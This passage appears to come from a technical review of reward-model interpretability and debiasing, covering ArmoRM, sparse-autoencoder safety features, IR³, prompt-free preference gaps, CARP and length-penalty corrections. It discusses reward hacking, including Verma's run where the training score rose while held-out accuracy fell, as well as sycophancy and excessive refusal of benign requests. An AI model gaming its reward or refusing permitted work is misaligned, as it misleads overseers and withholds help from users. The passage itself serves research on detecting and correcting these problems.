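The weights are constant for a single prompt, so the reward is additive in the objectives. Raising one objective's score by 0.1 adds the same amount to the reward whatever the other scores are. But the weights change from prompt to prompt. Suppose a refusal scores 1 for safety and 0 for helpfulness, an answer scores the reverse, and verbosity plays no part. If a harmful prompt gets weights of 0.8 on safety and 0.2 on helpfulness, the refusal's reward is 0.6 higher than the answer's. If a benign prompt gets weights of 0.1 and 0.9, the refusal's reward is 0.8 lower.

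Wang and colleagues made the weights vary with the prompt so that safety would count for more when a prompt invites an unsafe answer. The safety score itself is a second source of interaction, because it also depends on the prompt: an answer about a video game is safe and a bomb recipe isn't. An auditor can separate the two sources by scoring everything again with the weights held at their averages. Any interaction that remains comes from the objective scores.

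The model scored 89.0 on *RewardBench*, compared with 83.6 for a Bradley-Terry model of the same size. Wang and colleagues don't report results for a version with fixed weights, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from letting the weights vary.

An auditor can account exactly for the reward gap between two responses to a prompt by multiplying each weight by the difference in the corresponding objective score. The names of the objectives are less reliable than this arithmetic. RLHFlow's model card for ArmoRM gives an example prompt that asks for synonyms of "beautiful", yet the largest coefficient, 0.199, is on code complexity. The next largest in magnitude are verbosity, at −0.109, and instruction-following, at 0.079. The verbosity coefficient is negative because the correction subtracts verbosity from the other objectives.

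The code complexity head was trained on ratings of code, so its score for a list of synonyms presumably reflects something else. The five HelpSteer objectives are easier to check because annotators had rated this same answer. They gave it 3 for helpfulness, and the model predicted 2.78.

Overlap between the objectives makes the weights even harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues kept near-duplicates as separate objectives, such as helpfulness rated by people and helpfulness rated by GPT-4. When two objectives rise and fall together, training can shift weight from one to the other without changing the ranking of responses much. A small weight on truthfulness is therefore poor evidence that truthfulness doesn't affect the reward, because the weight on correctness may already reward truthful responses.

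The verbosity correction removes a correlation only on average over one dataset, so the reward model could still prefer long explanations and short factual answers.

### Features found by sparse autoencoders

Later work lets the features come from the network instead of from rating forms. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, which first appeared in 2025, trained reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 safety comparisons. They then trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features on the network's state three quarters of the way through. To find features related to safety, they compared each feature's total activation on chosen responses, h⁺, with its total on rejected ones, h⁻:

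s = (h⁺ − h⁻) / (h⁺ + h⁻ + C)

C is a constant that keeps rarely active features from getting extreme values. Shi and colleagues took the features with the largest positive or negative s, had GPT-4o rate their relevance to safety, and kept 32 that received the top rating. These features include refusing to give illegal guidance, protecting personal data, avoiding stereotypes, insulting language, and hacking. On a random sample of 500 features, GPT-4o and human raters gave the same rating more than 80% of the time.

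In their main test, Shi and colleagues reversed the labels of the 5% of training pairs in which the 32 features most favoured the chosen response, and trained the smaller model again. Accuracy on safety fell from 92.3% to 71.8%, while accuracy on ordinary chat stayed near 90%. When they reversed a random 5% of the labels instead, accuracy on safety was 92.8%. The features pick out the comparisons from which a reward model learns about safety, but this doesn't establish that the trained network uses those features to compute its score.

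In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove that the way a feature varies with a model's behaviour does not in general determine what happens when someone edits the feature. They tested this on ordinary language models. For the sentence "In Turkey, people commonly speak", switching off the top-ranked feature barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while switching off the feature ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. Across four models, predictions from a regression on activations got the direction of such effects right in 17% to 35% of cases. Predictions from the network's gradient, which measures how the output responds to a tiny change in its internal state, were right in 91% to 97%. The gradient includes a feature's influence through later layers, so it would improve on direct attribution for reward models too, with only one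 extra pass through the network per prompt.

In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) avoid the problem of later layers by cutting a language model off halfway. They attach the autoencoder's encoder there and train a head that takes only the features as input. The score is then exactly Σ_i w_i z_i(x,y), where z_i is the activation of feature i and w_i is its weight. The design loses little accuracy. Their largest version scored 73.6 on *RewardBench 2*, higher than the other models they list.

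In this model, the features for harmful advice and derogatory language have negative weights, and the feature for ethical considerations has a positive one. The "calculations and programming" feature has one of the largest positive weights in the published examples. Two answers to the same mathematics question may activate this feature equally. Its contribution then cancels out of the reward gap and is part of the prompt offset, so the large weight doesn't necessarily mean the model prefers technical answers.

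### Checks in more than one context

Shi and colleagues directly compared safety and chat contexts in one experiment. They took a feature that GPT-4o had linked to refusing harmful requests and discouraging violence, and multiplied its activation by five. The average score of chosen responses rose by 1.04 points in 20 safety pairs and by 0.02 in 20 chat pairs. They conclude that the feature is specific to safety.

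The result shows that the feature is nearly inactive in ordinary chat. But good answers to ordinary questions seldom contain refusals, and multiplying an activation of zero by five changes nothing, so these 40 pairs can't show whether the feature responds to any refusal or only to refusals of harmful requests. Testing the same refusal after a harmful prompt and after a benign one would distinguish these possibilities.

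In Shi and colleagues' data, the examples for the feature "refusal to provide illegal guidance" include a pair in which annotators preferred a refusal to instructions for manipulating online polls. In another pair, they rejected the refusal in favour of an explanation of how to turn a copyrighted cartoon into an animated image. Shi and colleagues argue that comparing chosen with rejected responses limits the problems caused by features whose meaning depends on context, because such features contribute little to s. But the method can therefore miss these features. If annotators favour refusal on half the prompts and reject it equally strongly on the other half, h⁺ equals h⁻, s is 0, and the search discards a feature that matters on every prompt.

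Zhang and colleagues tested a safety feature by changing its weight. Scores rose for chosen responses to safety prompts and hardly changed for all other responses. The study grouped rejected responses to safety prompts with all responses to other prompts, so a large shift on a few wrongly refused requests could go unnoticed.

*IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs a reward by comparing a language model's responses before and after training, then splits it into features with fixed weights. It flags a feature as suspicious if the feature's average contribution on known examples of reward hacking, where a response scores well without being good, is more than two standard deviations above its usual level. One of the three test settings is excessive refusal.

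Their simplest repair removes a flagged feature's contribution on every prompt. Suppose refusing scores 3 points higher than answering on harmful prompts and, wrongly, 1 point higher on benign ones, and that a general refusal feature contributes 4 points to both gaps. Removing it changes the gaps to −1 and −3. The model would stop favouring refusals of benign requests, but it would also start to favour answering harmful ones. Beigi and colleagues report that capabilities stay within 3% of the original model's, but this reversal could leave such an overall figure almost unchanged if few test prompts are harmful.

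## Training methods that separate out the context-free part

Deleting a feature from a trained reward model can worsen its scores on prompts where the feature was useful. Some methods instead try to keep unwanted features from developing during training. They separate what depends only on the response from what also depends on the prompt, and either suppress the response-only part or strengthen the rest.

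*ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), an early example, dealt only with length. It put two linear heads on one network and fitted the sum of their scores to human choices. Extra loss terms pushed one head's score to correlate with response length and the other's to be uncorrelated with it. *ODIN* then discarded the length head and trained the language model on the other, which was meant to measure quality. This approach requires naming the unwanted feature in advance.

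### A split defined by preferences

Mao and colleagues wanted a method that needs no list of features. They write the reward for prompt x and response y as r₁(x,y) + r₂(y), where r₂ is the prompt-free part. If the reward gap between two responses is g(x) and the prompt-free gap is d, the prompt-related gap is g(x) − d.

Any value of d satisfies that equation, so Mao and colleagues add conditions. They turn each gap into a random vote between the two responses, using the Bradley-Terry probability:

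- The full vote favours the first response with probability σ(g(x)).
- The prompt-blind vote does so with the average of σ(g(x)) over prompts.
- The prompt-related vote does so with probability σ(g(x) − d).
- The prompt-free vote does so with probability σ(d).

The two conditions use mutual information, which measures how much knowing one random quantity reduces uncertainty about another and is zero when the two are independent. First, the prompt-related vote must have no mutual information with the prompt-blind vote. Second, the prompt-free vote must have as much mutual information with the prompt-blind vote as with the full vote, so that it contains nothing specific to a prompt. Mao and colleagues prove that the second condition holds whenever d depends only on the responses.

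These conditions still allow a useless solution. If every prompt-related gap is plus infinity and every prompt-free gap is minus infinity, both votes always come out the same way. A constant reveals nothing about anything, so both conditions hold, but the split is meaningless. Mao and colleagues therefore look for the split whose prompt-related vote has the highest entropy, that is, the least predictable outcome. They prove that a split is optimal if, for every pair of responses,

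average over prompts of σ(g(x) − d) = 1/2

When the prompt is unknown, the prompt-related preference is then equally likely to go either way. The left side of the equation falls steadily as d rises, so a binary search finds d without training a second model. The search starts with an interval that contains d, tests the midpoint, and repeatedly keeps the half that contains it.

### How the prompt-free gap differs from a main effect

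Suppose the gaps under three equally likely prompts are 9, 0 and 0. The main effect in the functional ANOVA is their mean, 3. At d = 3, the average of σ(6), σ(−3) and σ(−3) is only 0.36, so d must be lower for the average to reach 0.5. It does so at a d of about 1.10, where the three terms are almost exactly 1, 0.25 and 0.25. Replacing the 9 with 9,000 would raise the mean to 3,000 but leave d at about 1.10, because the logistic function σ is already nearly flat at 9 − 1.10.

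The prompt-free gap also differs from what a scorer without access to the prompt would learn by Bradley-Terry training, which is the log-odds of the average preference:

| Gaps under different prompts | Mean gap | Prompt-free gap d | Log-odds of the average preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 0 and 0, equally likely | 3 | 1.10 | 0.69 |
| Refusal table, 90% benign prompts | −4.8 | −5.8 | −2.2 |
| 1,000,000 on 0.1% of prompts, −1 on the rest | 999 | −1.0 | −1.0 |

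Mao and colleagues use the example in the last row to reject the plain average. One response wins by a million points on one prompt in a thousand and loses by 1 point on every other prompt. Its mean score is much higher, although the other response wins on 99.9% of prompts. They also argue that comparisons don't determine the offset for each prompt, so scores from different prompts should not be averaged.

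The argument about offsets applies to averaging scores, but not to averaging gaps. In the example given for it, both responses are averaged over the same distribution of prompts, so the offsets cancel from the difference. They would matter only if the two averages covered different prompts. The disagreement is really about how much a rare, very large gap should count. A developer choosing one fallback message for every prompt might care a great deal that it does serious harm one time in a thousand, which affects the mean but has almost no effect on d.

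Another advantage of the mean gap is that it can always be written as a difference between scores, with one score per response. Suppose the gaps between A and B are 9, 0 and 0 under three prompts, and those between B and C are 0, 9 and 0. The gaps between A and C are then 9, 9 and 0. The mean gaps are 3, 3 and 6, so the gap between A and C is the sum of the other two. The prompt-free gaps are 1.10, 1.10 and 7.90. No context-free score b(y) can produce all three, because the first two add up to only 2.20. This rarely causes trouble in ordinary preference data, because most responses appear in only one pair.

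Like any main effect, d depends on a reference distribution, which here is a set of weights on prompts. In principle, each prompt's weight is its probability given the two responses. If the developer's own language model wrote the responses, the weights can be calculated from its probability of writing them under each prompt. But a long answer is far more probable under its own prompt than under an unrelated one, so nearly all the weight will fall on one prompt and nearly the whole gap will count as prompt-free. For other datasets, Mao and colleagues give the real prompt a fixed weight p and divide the rest among randomly chosen prompts. If the gap is 4 under the real prompt and 0 under the others, d is 0.4 when p is 10%, 2 when p is 50%, and 3.6 when p is 90%.

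### Choosing which comparisons to train on

Mao and colleagues use d to decide which comparisons to train on next, rather than subtracting it from the reward. At each step, the algorithm computes the prompt-free gap between the chosen and rejected responses in a batch. It trains on the pairs whose gap is below a threshold and puts the others back for later, up to a limited number of times. The threshold is a moving average of the boundary between a cluster of low gaps and a cluster of high gaps.

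Bradley-Terry training raises the total reward gap between the chosen and rejected responses, but it doesn't determine whether the prompt-free or the prompt-dependent part of the gap grows. If the chosen response already has the higher prompt-free reward, more training on that pair may strengthen a preference that ignores the prompt. If the prompt-free part favours the rejected response, training on the pair either corrects that preference or teaches the model something about the prompt.

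They tested the method on two datasets with deliberate problems, both built from SHP, a public collection of preferences from Reddit. In one, the chosen response was the longer one in 80% of pairs. In the other, they copied half of the comparisons, reversed the labels in the copies, and added a request for the longest or shortest possible response, so that the reversed label was correct. They also trained larger models on 300,000 ordinary comparisons and included RRM, a method that adds artificial prompt-response pairs to the training data. The accuracies below are averages over the four sections of *RewardBench*:

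| Training data | Starting model | Ordinary training (%) | RRM (%) | Prioritised training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length-biased | LLaMA-3.2-1B | 50.6 | – | 55.8 |
| With reversed copies | LLaMA-3.2-1B | 46.4 | – | 51.3 |
| Ordinary comparisons | LLaMA-3-8B | 72 | 77 | 82 |
| Ordinary comparisons | Mistral-7B | 66 | 70 | 75 |

The experiment with reversed copies bears most directly on interactions, because the same two responses appear under two prompts with opposite labels. With ordinary training, the model learned the easy rule in the copies and favoured the responses people had originally rejected. Prioritising recovered most of the lost accuracy. But a model trained on the original comparisons alone reached 52.0%, so the method may have succeeded mainly by avoiding the copies. *RewardBench* doesn't test whether the model learned to prefer a short answer when the prompt asks for one.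 These small models also scored close to the 50% expected from guessing.

The results from the larger models are better evidence that the method is useful. When a reward model trained on SHP picked the best of 32 responses, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval was 44.7% with prioritised training, 41.1% with RRM and 35.8% with ordinary training.

Better accuracy doesn't show that the split caused the improvement. A pair with a low prompt-free gap often has a low total gap too, especially when the real prompt has a large weight, so the algorithm partly selects comparisons that the model still gets wrong. The natural control would be to prioritise pairs by total gap instead. A benchmark such as *RMGAP*, which presents the same responses under several prompts, would directly test whether the reward model had come to depend more on the prompt.

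Mao and colleagues acknowledge that their additive form may not suit every reward model or dataset, so they don't use the prompt-related part, r₁, as a score. Any reward can be written as this sum, since r₁ may depend on anything, but r₂ can't always be interpreted as the effect of the response. They illustrate this with an artificial reward that multiplies the length of a response by how well it suits the prompt. Doubling an average-length response then adds 1 point if it suits the prompt and 0.1 if it doesn't, so length has no single effect. Their additive method still gave lower prompt-free gaps to most pairs in which the chosen response was shorter. It can therefore flag comparisons that go against a length bias even when it measures the bias incorrectly.

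### Rewarding responses that reveal the prompt

Lu and colleagues try to strengthen the context-dependent part instead of holding back the other one. Their method, CARP, uses the decoder described earlier, which predicts a numerical summary of the prompt from the response. The squared error of that prediction, s(x,y), is low when the response makes the prompt easy to recover. With the decoder frozen, they train the reward model to minimise

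−log σ( [r(x,y_c) − r(x,y_r)] + k·[s(x,y_c) − s(x,y_r)] )

where y_c is the chosen response, y_r the rejected one, and k a positive constant. Suppose people's choices imply log-odds of 2 in favour of the chosen response, and its lower error makes the second term −1. The reward gap then has to reach 3 to fit the data. In general, the best-fitting reward is the ordinary one minus k·s(x,y).

CARP therefore keeps existing context-free preferences and adds an interaction to them. It also adds a new context-free penalty, because a stock reply such as "I don't know" reveals little about any prompt and so has a high error for almost all of them.

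The constant k is very large, 64,000 for the bigger of the two models, because differences in s are tiny. Lu and colleagues turn off the extra term when the chosen response's error exceeds the rejected one's by more than 0.005, which happens in about 7% of training pairs. Taken at face value, these settings turn a difference of 0.001 into 64 points of reward. Such differences are probably common, so the term may give almost full weight to comparisons where the decoder agrees with the human choice and hardly any to most of the others. CARP may therefore be closer to Mao and colleagues' data selection than its formula suggests.

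The share of *RewardBench* pairs that the 9-billion-parameter model ranked correctly rose from 83.2% to 86.8%. That figure gives more weight to sections with more pairs. The section scores show a mixed picture:

| 9-billion-parameter model | Chat (%) | Hard chat (%) | Safety (%) | Reasoning (%) | Section average (%) | All pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 96.4 | 63.4 | 89.7 | 82.9 | 83.1 | 83.2 |
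| RRM | 97.2 | 68.0 | 81.0 | 91.4 | 84.4 | 85.9 |
| CARP | 94.7 | 68.9 | 88.2 | 89.9 | 85.4 | 86.8 |

For the 2-billion-parameter model, CARP raised the share of all pairs from 72.5% to 74.5%, but RRM reached 75.5%.

Several controls tested whether the decoder's error is only another stylistic cue. The error had almost no correlation with response length. Lu and colleagues also had a language model write a long version of each chosen response, a shorter version of that text with the same content, and a long version that drifted off topic. On helpfulness prompts, the ordinary 9-billion-parameter model favoured one length by about three to one, while CARP's choices split 48 to 52. When both versions were long, the ordinary model chose the on-topic one 50% of the time and CARP chose it 64% of the time.

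The mathematical justification also assumes additivity. It represents a response as the sum of a part that reflects the prompt's intent and a part that reflects style, and it assumes the two are independent. But the response length people want depends on what they ask, so style can be part of what the prompt calls for.

### Context-free preferences that are worth keeping

Mao and colleagues call a large prompt-free gap a prejudice. The word fits a preference for length on every prompt. But clarity and honesty deserve reward under nearly every prompt, so a good reward model should have a large main effect for both.

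The earlier sycophancy example shows how badly the label can mislead. The true answer won by 5 points with users who believed it and lost by 1 point with users who believed the false one. If both kinds of user are equally common, the prompt-free gap, the reward for truth, is 2. The prompt-related gap, the reward for agreement, is +3 or −3 depending on which answer the user believes. With a threshold near zero, the algorithm would postpone comparisons in which people chose the true answer and train on those in which they chose the false answer that agreed with the user.

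This case is invented, and the algorithm only delays further training on those comparisons, so honesty keeps whatever reward it already has. The 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on safety rose from 67% to 81%, so there is no sign of damage in that area. But the threshold always separates pairs with low gaps from those with high gaps, whatever the reason for the gap, so training on some comparisons that teach honesty will be delayed along with training on those that teach length. Mao and colleagues planted an undesirable context-free preference in their data. Planting a desirable one, such as a preference for accurate statements, would show how much of it the method suppresses.

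ODIN would probably not change the reward for honesty unless honesty correlates with length. It is more likely to change the reward for clarity, because if clear answers tend to be short, a head whose output must be uncorrelated with length has to offset some of that reward.

When a true and a false answer reveal the prompt equally well, CARP's extra term is zero and ordinary training on human preferences continues. Lu and colleagues concede that a false but relevant answer could still gain from the method. An honest "I don't know" is at a disadvantage to a confident guess, because the guess reveals more about the question. Refusals have the same problem, and accuracy on safety fell at both model sizes, from 83.2% to 79.1% and from 89.7% to 88.2%, even with the cut-off in place.

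*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) gives a better definition of an unwanted feature. A feature is spurious if the true reward doesn't depend on it once the prompt and the other features are fixed. By this definition, honesty isn't spurious even if its main effect is large, and agreement with the user can be spurious even though it is an interaction. Applying the definition requires knowing the true reward, which preference data alone can't provide.

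### Corrections that pass the audit

Removing a feature from the reward can have unexpected effects even when the feature is spurious. Lamparth and colleagues study corrections that estimate how strongly a reward depends on a feature and subtract that contribution. The estimate comes from an audit distribution, the collection of prompts and responses on which the auditor measures the reward, but the language model trains on responses it writes itself.

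They classify a correction by whether the trained language model's true reward rises or falls and whether the average of any other spurious feature changes. In a success, the true reward rises and no other spurious feature changes. In what they call a contaminated success, the true reward rises but another spurious feature also changes. In a substitution, another spurious feature changes and the true reward doesn't rise. In an overcorrection, the true reward falls although no other spurious feature changes. According to their theorem, all four outcomes can produce identical results on the audit distribution, even for an auditor who knows the true reward of every response there.

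In the proof, each response has three numbers, for length, confidence and quality. The true reward is quality, and the reward model's score is the sum of all three. In the audit data, the three numbers are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. A regression gives each a coefficient of 1, and the correction subtracts length, leaving confidence plus quality.

Now let the starting language model write responses in which length correlates with the other two. If the distribution is Gaussian, removing length from the reward changes the trained model's average confidence by −ρ_LC/τ and its average quality by −ρ_LQ/τ. Here ρ_LC is the correlation of length with confidence, ρ_LQ is its correlation with quality, and τ is the price of drifting from the starting model. With τ = 1, four starting models give four outcomes:

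| Length–confidence correlation | Length–quality correlation | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The audit data, the reward model and the correction are the same in every row, so no calculation on the audit data can distinguish the rows. The third row is an odd example of substitution because confidence falls, but the definition counts any change in another spurious feature. If the length–confidence correlation were set to −0.5, confidence would rise by 0.5 instead, and the audit would look the same.

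The theorem depends on a difference between the audit data and the language model's own responses. An auditor who samples from the starting model and knows τ can reweight those samples to estimate the effects of training, although the estimate is unreliable if training favours responses that the starting model rarely writes. Lamparth and colleagues also prove that measuring the models trained with and without the correction distinguishes the outcomes. This follows almost directly from the definitions, but it gives developers a practical reason to test a corrected reward by optimising against it, and to track length, confidence and sycophancy as well as quality.

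### A length penalty that reduced accuracy

Lamparth and colleagues demonstrated the problem by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on the scores of a Skywork reward model. They subtracted a penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens and trained four models at each level. The table compares no penalty with the largest one:

| | No penalty | 8 points per 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
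| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (AUROC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, open-ended questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change, and sycophancy showed no statistically significant change. Someone who measured only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have judged the penalty a success. Without the penalty, confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed at the untrained model's levels, so the penalty caused the change in both.

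The explanation is less certain. Lamparth and colleagues attribute the result to pressure shifting from length to confidence, since reward models tend to score confident answers higher. A simpler possibility is that shorter answers leave less room to express doubts and work towards the right answer. Training with the length penalty but no reward model would help separate the two explanations. Whatever the cause, accuracy fell by 15 percentage points, much more than confidence rose. The penalty per token is the same on every prompt, whether the extra words are padding or a necessary qualification.

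Their re-evaluation of an earlier correction shows more directly how an average can hide an interaction. The correction adjusts a reward model's scores so that they no longer rise with length. On AlpacaEval, it reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length, pooled over all prompts, from 0.316 to 0.037. But within individual prompts, four of the five reward models now tended to score shorter answers higher, and for three of them the correlation was stronger than before the correction. On GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, all five tended to score longer answers higher within prompts.

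Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published methods for reducing such biases and found none that reported enough evidence to certify success. Twelve showed an improvement in trained or selected responses, but without tracking changes in other features. Similarly, the main results of Mao and colleagues and of Lu and colleagues include win rates for selected responses, but not whether those responses became more confident or more sycophantic.

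### Weighted sums under optimisation

Additive rewards can also fail when a developer writes every term by hand. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes training a 4-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching a document collection. The reward was a weighted sum of five terms that rewarded correct answers and answers grounded in the retrieved text, and penalized excessive searches, repeated queries and badly formed commands. A wrong answer could therefore still earn points for good form. Between steps 500 and 1,000, the training score rose to about 0.50, while accuracy on held-out questions fell from 26.8% to 19.9%.

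Verma concluded that changing the weights would only move the problem, and replaced the sum with

reward = F + F·σ(F)·(sum of the other terms)

where F measures the overlap between the answer and the correct one, from 0 to 1. Suppose the other terms add up to 0.5. Under the plain sum, a completely wrong answer earns 0.5 and a correct one 1.5. Under the new formula they earn 0 and about 1.37. The value of good form now depends on whether the answer is right, so the fix is an interaction.

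The evidence comes from one developer's small experiments, and two evaluations of the best model gave different results, 30.8% and 23.1%. The comparisons between rewards are still informative. A run without the interaction kept working but performed worse, while a run that rewarded only correctness collapsed into pointless searching. Rewarding good form helped, but it worked better when the reward also depended on correctness. As a side effect, the formula cancels penalties as well as bonuses when an answer is completely wrong, so a model that is going to fail can repeat the same search without being penalized.
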